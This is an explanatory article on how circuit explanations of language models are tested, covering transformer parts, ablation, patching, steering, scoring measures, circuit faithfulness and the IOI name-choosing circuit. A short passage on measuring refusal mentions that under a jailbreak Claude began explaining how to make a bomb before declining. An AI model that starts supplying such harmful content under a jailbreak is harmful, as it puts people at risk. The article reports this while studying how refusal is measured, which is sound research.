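# How circuit explanations of language models are tested against what the models do

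## What a circuit explanation is and what it claims

A circuit explanation describes how a neural network produces one particular behaviour. It identifies the internal parts that produce the behaviour and describes how they act on one another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer the computations inside neural networks, have proposed such explanations for how language models rhyme, add numbers, recall facts and refuse requests.

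A model's output is rarely enough to determine which computation produced it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model may have computed the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it may have memorised the ending of a similar sentence in its training data. To find out which, a researcher has to look inside the model, form a hypothesis, and test it by interfering with the computation.

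The word "circuit" in this sense comes from work on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a vision network called InceptionV1 and found neurons that respond to curves at particular angles. They worked out from the connections between neurons how simpler line and curve detectors feed these neurons. They then built a substitute by setting its connection strengths by hand according to this account, and it behaved much like the original. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) applied the approach to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, but only to toy versions with at most two layers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) drew graphs of the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial product, using the Dallas prompt as their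 introductory example.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words or special characters) and produces one new token at a time. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer then adds something to the vector at each position, and Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer $i$ is

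$$\mathbf{r}^{(i)} = \mathbf{r}^{(i-1)} + \mathbf{a}^{(i)} + \mathbf{m}^{(i)}$$

where $\mathbf{a}^{(i)}$ is the output of the layer's attention heads, $\mathbf{m}^{(i)}$ is the output of its MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron), and $\mathbf{r}^{(0)}$ is the vector the token started with.

Attention heads move information between positions. In the Dallas prompt the answer has to appear after the last token, "is", while the name of the city comes just before it, at a different position, so at least one head must carry something about Dallas forward. The output of a head at position $i$ is

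$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{i,j}\, W_V\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$. $A_{i,j}$ sets how much position $i$ takes from position $j$, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information is moved. The $A_{i,j}$ make up the head's attention pattern, which changes from prompt to prompt, while the matrices stay the same.

An MLP layer consists of neurons and works on each position separately. Each neuron computes a single number, called its activation, from the residual stream, then adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number back to the stream.

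After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a function called the softmax turns them into next-token probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{y_k}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}$$

The difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the logit of "Austin" exceeds that of "Sacramento" by 2, "Austin" is about 7.4 times as probable. Much of the work on circuits measures behaviour by this difference.

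Because each part of the model adds its output to the stream, a researcher can remove or replace one part's contribution and let the rest of the model run. But the later parts then compute from an altered stream, so any change in the model's output combines the direct effect of the edit with its indirect effects through those later parts.

### From neurons to features

Single neurons often seem to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to use as units of explanation, even though they are the obvious choice. One neuron in InceptionV1 responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues ruled out that it was detecting some subtle property they all share. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Circuits made of these neurons are even harder to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, that one connection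 may stand for 25 different relations.

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons, so that each neuron helps represent several concepts. A concept would then correspond to a direction, which is a particular mixture of neurons. To recover these mixtures, researchers train a second network that re-expresses the model's activity through a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at once. A sparse autoencoder does this for the activations at one place in the model. A transcoder uses such units to compute the output of MLP layers, so it can stand in for those layers. The units are called features, as are directions that researchers find by other means. Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features in total, each of which can write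 to several layers.

A person names a feature after reading the texts on which it is active. If most of the texts are about Texas, the person labels the feature "Texas". The label is a guess about the feature's role, and sometimes a poor one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence that automatic scores for such labels can be high even on random structure.

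Late in 2026 several researchers argued again for using neurons to explain models. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread the classic examples of superposition, including one he had helped to find. He estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, where a pole is either the positive or the negative activations of a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what makes it active. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, because it responds to both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled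 cases or fewer.

It is less clear whether this makes explanations shorter. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations at every step raised one model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in error across 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. The count can be manageable on a narrow task. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 MLP neurons to account for nearly all of Llama 3.1 8B's preference for the grammatically correct verb, but they concede that a reasonably comprehensive neuron circuit still has too many parts for a person to interpret easily. Neurons do have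 the advantage of being exact, because they are part of the model, whereas a trained set of features only approximates it.

### Component circuits and attribution graphs

A circuit is a subset of a model's internal parts, with their connections, that a researcher holds responsible for a given behaviour. In a component circuit, the parts are the model's own attention heads and MLP layers. In a much-studied example, the model completes a sentence in which John and Mary go to the store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, and it supplies the name "Mary". The key parts of this circuit are attention heads called name movers, which copy a name from earlier in the text to the end. A component circuit normally covers a family of prompts built on one pattern. Researchers can intervene on its parts directly, but a head may carry several kinds of information, and identifying the head doesn't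 show which kind matters.

An attribution graph is finer-grained and covers only one prompt. Its nodes are features, input tokens and errors, and its edges show how much each node contributes to the next. Researchers build the graph by replacing the model's MLP layers with transcoder features and correcting the result so that it matches the original model on that prompt. They then group features with similar roles into supernodes. For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues' graph leads from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "say Austin".

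The graph therefore describes a substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the researchers treat it as a source of hypotheses that they still have to test on the original model. They also say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published graphs show those successes.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Most of the evidence comes from three kinds of intervention. The first, ablation, removes a part's contribution. For example, a researcher might run the Dallas prompt with one attention head's output set to zero, to its average over many texts, or to its value on another prompt, and check whether "Austin" is still the model's top prediction.

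Patching overwrites an activation with one from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of saving an MLP layer's output on "The Louvre is in", inserting it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and observing the logits of "Paris" and "Rome". The prompts form a contrastive pair, differing only in the landmark. A part that encodes only that the text is English, or that a place name should follow, has a similar activation in both runs. Patching that part therefore changes little, whereas setting it to zero could stop the model from answering correctly.

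Steering strengthens, weakens or reverses the activation of a feature or neuron. For example, a researcher might suppress the "Texas" features to see whether the model names the capital of another state. Arora and colleagues write steering as multiplying an activation by a number $\alpha$. An $\alpha$ of 1 changes nothing, an $\alpha$ of 0 amounts to ablation, and a negative $\alpha$ reverses the activation's sign.

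### Five claims and what would refute them

Researchers may make any of five claims about a circuit they publish, and it's easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another. Here are the five claims as they apply to the two-step account of the Dallas prompt.

| Claim | What it asserts on the Dallas prompt | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A part is active | "Texas" features are active while the model processes the prompt | The features are inactive, or equally active when the prompt names Oakland |
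| A part is necessary | Without the "Texas" features, "Austin" is no longer the top answer | "Austin" stays on top after ablation |
| The named parts suffice | The "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin" features produce the answer with the rest of the model ablated | "Austin" loses its lead |
| The parts act in the stated order | "Dallas" features raise "Texas" features, which in turn raise "say Austin" features | Suppressing "Dallas" leaves "Texas" unchanged, or lowers "say Austin" just as much when "Texas" is held fixed |
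| The account is general | The same steps, with other states, produce the answers for other cities | The matching interventions fail on those prompts |

It is easy to show that a feature is active, but that is weak evidence that it contributes to the model's output. "Texas" features could be active on any text that mentions Dallas, including one about the city's weather, and contribute nothing to the answer "Austin". Joshi and colleagues class findings of activity as association. Showing that a feature contributes to an answer requires an intervention.

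A survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), calls a part necessary if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that part is active. A part can meet either condition without meeting the other, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two small circuits. In the first, the output requires both A and B. Removing either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one in a run where both are corrupted does not bring it back. In the second, either A or B is enough. Restoring one in such a run brings the behaviour back, but removing one from a normal run has no effect because the other is still there.

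Language models contain either-or arrangements. When researchers ablate a name mover head, normally idle backup heads take over part of its job, and one study estimated that this compensates for about 70% of the lost effect. Lindsey and colleagues report that a shortcut coexists with the two-step route on the Dallas prompt. The model might therefore still answer "Austin" without the "Texas" features, even if those features ordinarily contribute to the answer. That result would refute the claim that the features are necessary but leave open whether they take part.

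Some tests of sufficiency are much stronger than others. Suppose a researcher takes the "say Austin" features from the Dallas run and patches them into a run on the Oakland prompt, and the answer changes from "Sacramento" to "Austin". This is no evidence for a Texas step, because the patched features already carry the result of the earlier steps, whatever those were. Keeping the whole proposed circuit and ablating everything else is a much stronger test, because each earlier step then has to work with only the inputs included in the explanation.

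The order in which parts act is harder still to establish, because different wirings can give identical results when a researcher patches whole parts. "Dallas" features might act on the answer through "Texas" features, or they might act on it directly while the "Texas" features receive the same signal and only amplify it. Suppressing either group lowers the model's score for "Austin" in both cases. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching to tell these cases apart, because it changes what one part receives from another and leaves all other connections alone.

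Showing that a circuit claim is general requires testing it on other prompts, however thoroughly one prompt has been studied. Patching results hold for the prompts the researcher used, and Lindsey and colleagues describe their own case studies as existence proofs, meaning that a mechanism operates in the context studied and perhaps elsewhere. Extending a claim to another model is a further step. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) discusses which aspects of the claim should also hold there, since a second model might carry out the same steps in different heads or layers. The Dallas case is somewhat encouraging, because Arora and colleagues sorted neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct into six groups that match the categories from Claude.

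None of the five claims implies that a circuit is the only one that fits. Joshi and colleagues point out that a successful ablation establishes an effect for that kind of ablation on those prompts, and that a different set of parts might have passed the same test. Papers often don't state the assumptions that would rule out these alternatives. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) proposes that authors list these assumptions, test at least one core assumption, and say how their conclusions would change if it failed.

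## Choosing the behaviour, the prompts and the measure

Before testing any of these claims, a researcher has to define the behaviour in a form a computer can score. This requires a set of prompts, a second prompt to pair with each, one or more tokens to watch, and a number to compute from the model's output. Changing any of these can change which parts of the model are included in the circuit.

### What makes a behaviour suitable

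The model has to perform the behaviour reliably, and measuring this is safer than assuming it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, checked three models on four common tasks before looking for circuits. GPT-2 Small got no additions right, so they left addition out for that model. In another task, entity binding, the prompt lists objects and the boxes that hold them, then asks what one box contains. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct surprisingly did better with more boxes, answering 67.8% of prompts correctly with two and 98.2% with five.

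The behaviour should show up in a single token, because most of the methods explain one next-token prediction at a time. It should also be testable with a pair of prompts that differ only in the relevant fact. The rival accounts of the mechanism have to predict different results for at least one intervention, so that an experiment can tell them apart.

Rhyming meets these conditions fairly well. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have chosen the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line, as the researchers expected, or it might have chosen "rabbit" in advance and written towards it. Only the second account predicts that replacing the "rabbit" features with those for another word at the line break, before the second line begins, will change how that line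 ends. The last word is a good target because few words both rhyme and make sense. But by the time the model predicts it, the line already contains "like a starving", which does much to make "rabbit" fit. The researchers therefore also traced what led the model to write "like", and had it rewrite whole lines.

Factual recall is easier to score, since the right answer is known. The Dallas prompt also has a middle step, Texas, that never appears in the output and that a researcher can try to change separately. If the model looks up the capital of whichever state its active features represent, swapping "Texas" features for "California" features should produce "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin gives no reason to expect that change. However, on the original prompt both routes produce "Austin", so the score for that token doesn't show how much each contributed.

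To study refusal, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which form a toxic gas when mixed. Claude refused, although it would advertise either substance alone. The single-substance requests are natural paired prompts, because a model that reacts only to one alarming word should refuse them too. Claude's training taught it to begin refusals with "I apologize", so the researchers treated the first "I" as a proxy for the decision to refuse.

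Refusal is harder to measure from a single word than completing a rhyme or naming a capital, because a reply can start with "I", as many refusals do, and go on to help. A reply can also start to help and then refuse. Under one jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals), Claude began to explain how to make a bomb and only then declined to give details. A first-token measure would count that reply as compliance. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that, among 11,000 labelled prompts for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, replies opening with "I can't" made up about 88% of refusals. Yet the probability of that opening separated refused from answered prompts with an AUROC of only 0.764, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

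The opening word of a reply does not necessarily carry the refusal. In ten example replies traced in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), "sorry" is the third token and the first word of the actual refusal, such as "cannot", is the seventh. Different kinds of refusal also open differently. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that the signal for declining out of ignorance in Qwen3-1.7B pointed most strongly to the word "as". The study scores the first token and also uses a judge to score whole replies, because it holds that an opener only makes a refusal likely.

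Another option is to redesign the task so that one token is enough to measure the behaviour. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, wrote 129 two-choice questions and paired each with a statement that the user intended harm. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of them correctly without the statement and 48.1% correctly with it. The model might have lost track of the right answer, or retrieved it and then switched letters in a late layer, or failed to retrieve it because something blocked the attention heads that normally do so. These explanations differ on whether the "correct answer" feature still marks the right option and whether the heads still attend to it, and the researchers could check both. The output alone could not distinguish between the explanations, since 48.1% is about what guessing gives on two-choice questions.

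### From the template to the target token

Most component-circuit studies build their prompts from a template, a fixed sentence with slots, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". Corresponding words then sit at the same position in every prompt, so a researcher can patch one position at a time and average the effects over hundreds of prompts.

Fixed positions also hide distinctions between heads. If the answer is always the first name, a head that copies the first name looks the same as a head that copies the name mentioned only once. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using narrow variations to search for a circuit, then confirming it on a wide set of prompts that varies everything the hypothesis mentions. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) shows why the wide set matters. It traced a separate circuit for each correctly answered prompt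 of the John-and-Mary type in three models, and found that the circuits changed systematically with the structure of the prompt, with no single circuit for the task.

The paired prompt determines what patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda work through the options for "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to":

- Replacing the names with Alice and Bob shows where the model represents the names themselves.
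- Making Mary the giver keeps both names in place but changes the answer, which traces the value and position of the recipient.
- Making Alice the giver leaves no name repeated, which traces the parts that depend on the repetition.

For addition, Rai and colleagues paired "10 + 50 =" with an unrelated sum, "27 + 13 =", which changes both numbers and the answer at once. A circuit found with these pairs therefore covers more of the computation, but it is harder to tell from it what each part does.

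Pairs of prompts are also useful for attribution graphs, which by default show only active features and so miss any that matter because something has switched them off. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found such features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and focusing on features active in at least one prompt of each pair.

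The logit difference compares a right token with a wrong one, and the choice of wrong token affects which parts of the model count. Subtracting the logit of "Sacramento" from that of "Austin" cancels the contribution of any part that raises both capitals equally, whereas subtracting the logit of "Texas" counts that contribution in full. Tokenization can also limit which models are suitable for a task. Rai and colleagues could study addition in only one of their three models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, because the other two split most two- and three-digit numbers into several tokens.

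For refusal there is no obvious wrong token. *SDialog* (2025) averaged one model's first-token probabilities over harmless requests, and even the likeliest opener, "Here", reached only 0.26. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) avoids choosing one. It adds up the probabilities of a set of refusal openers to get $P_{\text{refusal}}$ and takes the log-odds:

$$\log\frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1-P_{\text{refusal}}}$$

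For Gemma 2B IT, the set contains only "I". *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) instead compares eight refusal tokens, including "Sorry" and "cannot", with eight compliance tokens, including "Sure" and "First". It repeats the measurement with 16 control vocabularies of the same size, because a layer that writes strongly to the residual stream may raise the scores of almost any set of words.

### What each measure misses

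The logit difference changes smoothly even when the model's top answer stays the same. On the task of choosing between two names, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports an average logit difference of about 3.5 between the right and wrong names, which makes the right name roughly 33 times as probable. A patch that cut the difference to 0.5 on every prompt would remove most of the model's preference, but counting changed answers would show no effect.

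But the logit difference ignores every token except the two in the subtraction. Suppose a researcher suppresses some features on the Dallas prompt, in a toy model with only three possible answers:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Austin" | 5 | 4 |
| Logit of "Sacramento" | 3 | 0 |
| Logit of "Texas" | 2 | 5 |
| Logit difference, "Austin" minus "Sacramento" | 2 | 4 |
| Probability of "Austin" | 84% | 27% |
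| Probability of "Texas" | 4% | 73% |

Suppressing some features could double the logit difference between "Austin" and another city, which looks like an improvement, while the model goes from usually answering "Austin" to usually answering "Texas". This could happen if the features represented "capital", because suppressing them would lower the logits of both cities. A researcher who reports a logit difference should therefore also report the probability or rank of the right answer.

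Probability also has a weakness, because it barely changes near 0 and 1, even when the logits change a lot. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) points out that raising a probability from 99% to 99.9999% takes a logit increase of 9.22 but adds less than one percentage point. The log-odds of the right answer don't have this problem, and they still take every other token into account. In the toy example, they fall from 1.7 to −1.0.

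The choice of paired prompt and measure can change which part of the prompt seems important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts. When the paired prompt had a different subject, the relative effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. When the researchers corrupted the prompt with random noise instead, the figures were 1.74 and 0.77.

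KL divergence compares the whole distribution before an intervention, $p$, with the distribution after it, $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

KL divergence is zero if nothing changes and about 1.2 in the toy example, so it captures the shift to "Texas" that the logit difference misses. It is useful for testing whether a circuit reproduces the model's full output. However, it does not distinguish changes for the better from changes for the worse, and it includes changes unrelated to the behaviour. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, note that studies use both KL divergence and logit difference to score circuits, and that an average score can hide failures on individual prompts.

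Sampling text is the most direct measure for behaviour that unfolds over several words. Lindsey and colleagues estimated how often a rewritten line ended in a given word from 500 samples per experiment, which gives a margin of error of about four percentage points when the true rate is near half. Sampling takes far more computation than reading one logit, and a person or a program has to judge the replies. After the first word, the samples also have different preceding text, which makes it harder to say which internal change caused a later word.

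### How selection enters

Researchers usually discard prompts or tasks on which the model fails. This makes sense for studying how the model gets answers right, but the resulting circuit may not describe what happens when the model gets them wrong. If a model has one method that usually works and another that often fails, filtering will make the first look more dominant than it is.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how much its filtering of prompts affected the circuits it found. It first found a circuit for each of four models using the prompt pairs that model got right, then repeated the search using the smaller set of pairs that all four got right. For Qwen 3 4B, 8,594 of the 8,836 connections in the second circuit were also in the first. This suggests that the exact choice of filter matters little, but both sets contain only successes, so the comparison doesn't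 show what is missed by excluding failures.

Filtering prompts by a proxy for the behaviour can be worse, because it can hide the proxy's errors. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* drops harmful prompts when the log-odds of a refusal opener are below zero, and harmless prompts when they are above zero. It then uses the same score for a quick check of its interventions. This filter removes any harmful request that the model refuses in unusual words, so the proxy will seem more accurate on the remaining prompts than it would on all of them.

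Even small changes to a prompt are a form of selection. Ameisen and colleagues put "calc:" before their addition problems because a small 18-layer model did much better with it. This is reasonable for a demonstration, but the model may add differently without the prefix.

The tool also affects which behaviours get studied. Attribution graphs in their original form take the attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why a head attends to one word rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph traces the answer "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally" but omits the interesting step, in which a head finds the word that followed "Aunt" last time. They chose case studies in which attention was not central, and Lindsey and colleagues call their own cases a biased sample shaped by the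 limits of their tools. The published graphs are therefore poor evidence about how common different mechanisms are. Goel and colleagues' two-choice questions would have been poorly suited to these graphs, because the mechanism they found works through attention.

### When a dataset holds more than one behaviour

All of this assumes that the prompts in a dataset share one mechanism. In May 2026, Rai and colleagues tested what happens when they don't. They used four tasks: choosing the right name, as with John and Mary; entity binding; addition; and completing a repeated sequence. For each pair of tasks that a model could do, they searched for a circuit on 600 prompts from one task, on 600 from the other, and on 600 split evenly between the two. They then scored each circuit separately on 200 new prompts from each task.

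Their main search method, EAP-IG, uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters on each prompt, then averages the estimates over the dataset. The researchers kept the 5% of connections with the highest averages. Because of the averaging, a connection that is vital for half the prompts and irrelevant to the rest still gets half the score it would get if it were vital for all of them, which may well be enough to put it in the circuit.

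In the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a score of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the full model's logit difference, and 0 means it does no better than a model with everything ablated. Scores can fall outside that range. Each cell gives the score on task A, then on task B.

| Tasks A and B | Circuit found on A | Circuit found on B | Circuit found on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, entity binding | 0.92, −0.17 | 0.12, 0.60 | 0.92, 0.70 |
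| Addition, names | 0.92, 0.04 | 0.15, 1.06 | 0.92, 0.84 |
| Addition, sequences | 0.92, 0.34 | 0.55, 0.74 | 0.90, 0.73 |
| Entity binding, names | 0.60, 0.50 | 0.29, 1.06 | 0.75, 0.86 |
| Entity binding, sequences | 0.60, 0.02 | −0.12, 0.74 | 0.79, 0.81 |
| Names, sequences | 1.06, 0.50 | 0.27, 0.74 | 0.94, 0.78 |

The addition circuit is worse than useless on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit does little for addition. Yet the mixture yields one circuit that handles both tasks about as well as the dedicated circuits do. The scores of 0.92 and 0.70 alone would give no reason to suspect two mechanisms.

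The mixed circuit seems to be mostly the two dedicated circuits combined. In the addition and entity-binding mixture, 28% of its connections appear in both dedicated circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. Llama has on the order of a million connections, so a 5% circuit has tens of thousands, more than enough for two mechanisms.

The contrast is starkest in GPT-2 Small, where the sequence circuit scores −0.47 on names and the mixed circuit scores 0.63 on both tasks. The mixture can also be uneven. When only 30% of the prompts came from the names task, the GPT-2 circuit reached 88% of the score of a circuit built for names alone. Ablating connections directly, without the gradient approximation, gave the same pattern for this pair of tasks.

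A cruder gradient method, EAP, reproduced the pattern in seven of nine pairs. One exception was the mixture of addition and entity binding on Llama, where the circuit scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding, so it in effect covered only addition. Rai and colleagues therefore claim only that the merging can happen without showing up in the score.

To test whether the same problem can arise within a single task, the researchers built 32 variants of the four tasks, changing the wording, the number of items or the kind of name, and checked whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the shortfall exceeded what resampling the test prompts could explain. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found on prompts that always asked about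 the first of eight boxes scored 0.93 on those prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth, a drop that testing only one position would not have revealed.

The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence of separate mechanisms within a task. The 86 cases that failed in only one direction are ambiguous, because one variant may need everything the other needs and something more.

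Differences between circuits are not enough to show that the mechanisms are separate. Makou and colleagues held a copying task fixed and varied only how common the words were, extracting 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits looked specialised for rare or common words, but they worked on each other's prompts, and repeated searches on equally common words also gave different circuits. Rai and colleagues' own figures also support this. The median overlap in connections was 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, so overlap could not distinguish the two groups, but testing each circuit on the other variant's prompts could.

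Rai and colleagues propose clustering prompts before searching for circuits, using the connections that seem to matter on each prompt and no task labels. On a mixture of name and sequence prompts given to GPT-2, their method produced seven clusters, each containing prompts from only one task. It also put the two prompt variants into different clusters in all seven pairs where neither variant's circuit transferred to the other. For the remaining pairs, the clusters were not consistently more informative than random groups. The clusters are hypotheses about which prompts share a mechanism, so a researcher still has to test each cluster's circuit on the other clusters' prompts.

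## Testing a component circuit by removing the rest of the model

The most direct way to test a candidate circuit is to ablate the rest of the model and measure how much of the behaviour remains on the chosen prompts. The result, called circuit faithfulness, is easy to misread because it depends on the ablation method as well as the circuit.

### Finding a candidate

Most searches treat the model as a network in which every attention head and MLP layer sends its output to all later ones. Researchers call these connections edges. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 12 layers and 144 attention heads, has 32,491 of them. The simplest way to find the important edges is to apply activation patching to one at a time, replacing the value it carries with the value from the paired prompt. If the measure changes by more than a chosen threshold, the edge goes into the circuit.

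ACDC, the method Makou and colleagues used to extract their 75 circuits, automates this. It works backwards from the output, ablates each connection in turn, and permanently discards it if the output barely changes. The order matters when either of two connections is enough on its own, because ACDC can discard the one it tests first but must then keep the other.

Patching tens of thousands of connections one at a time is slow, so many researchers estimate the effects from gradients. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores every connection at once, using one run on each prompt and one backward pass. In the notation that Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) use in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, the estimated effect of corrupting the connection from part $u$ to part $v$ is

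$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original and paired prompts, $L$ is the negative of the behavioural measure, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of $L$ with respect to the input of $v$, computed on the original prompt.

EAP assumes that the slope at the original prompt holds all the way to the paired one. Suppose an activation falls from 10 to 0 between the two prompts, and it adds its value to the logit difference, up to 5. Patching it lowers the logit difference by 5. But the slope at 10 is zero, so EAP gives the connection a score of zero.

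Hanna and colleagues' alternative, EAP-IG, borrows a technique called integrated gradients and averages the slope over several blends of the two prompts:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the token embeddings of the original and the paired prompt. They use five blends. If the activation in the example moves in step with the blend, it takes the values 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The slope is 1 at 2 and 4 and zero at the others, so the estimate is a drop of 4, close to the true drop of 5.

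On six tasks in GPT-2 Small, EAP-IG found circuits at least as faithful as EAP's, although real patching sometimes did better than both. Earlier studies had judged search methods by how many parts their circuits shared with ones people had found by hand. EAP scores well by that measure even where its circuits are less faithful, so Hanna and colleagues argue that measuring overlap can't replace testing the circuit itself.

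These methods start from scratch for every behaviour. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) instead trained a single agent to prune GPT-2 Small for twelve behaviours, then applied it unchanged to seven others. For predicting a gendered pronoun, the agent kept 628 connections, which reproduced the model's output almost perfectly. The agent still doesn't match a dedicated search on circuit size or compute.

### The faithfulness score

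To score a candidate, the researcher runs the original prompts with everything outside the circuit ablated, then places the result on a scale from the fully ablated model to the full model:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{S_{\text{circuit}} - S_{\text{ablated}}}{S_{\text{model}} - S_{\text{ablated}}}$$

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5, and the circuit alone 3.3. The circuit's faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8, which means it recovers 80% of the logit difference that full ablation removes.

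The circuit's score depends heavily on the fully ablated model's logit difference. If that were 2.0 instead of 0.5, the same circuit would score 0.65. If the paired prompts pushed the ablated model towards the wrong answer, with a logit difference of −4.0, the circuit would score 0.91. The circuit's own logit difference is 3.3 in all three cases. Comparing two published scores therefore requires knowing the logit difference under full ablation for each.

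Faithfulness above 1 means the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. This can happen when the researcher leaves out parts that work against that answer. If the example circuit had a logit difference of 4.7, it would score 1.2, which is as far from the full model's score of 1 as 0.8 is. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit in the small model Pythia-70m with a faithfulness of 3.48. Two other circuits in the paper scored 0.07 and 0.23, which suggests they omitted much of the mechanism.

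### The circuit for choosing between two names

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed the most studied component circuit to explain how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". They call this task indirect object identification, or IOI. Over 100,000 prompts, the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

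A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, drop the one that appears twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that they think carry out this procedure and sorted them into seven classes.

| Class | Role on the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
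| Induction heads | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first, which also signals the repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | Bring this signal to the end of the prompt and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | At the end of the prompt, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name when the ordinary name movers are missing |

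The researchers found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching. For each head, they replaced only its direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a sentence containing three unrelated names. Patching three of the heads sharply lowered the logit difference, and the researchers labeled these name movers; they labeled two others negative name movers because patching them raised it. They then looked for heads that affect where the name movers attend, found four S-inhibition heads, and traced the inputs of those heads in turn.

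"Interpretability in the Wild" also checks the heads' roles in other ways. If a name mover copies names, its weights should raise the logit of almost any name it receives as input. In simulations, the input name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The explanation covers only attention. When Wang and colleagues tested the circuit alone, they left all the model's MLP layers intact. They found that the model usually still works when one MLP layer is ablated, but fails when all of them after the first are ablated.

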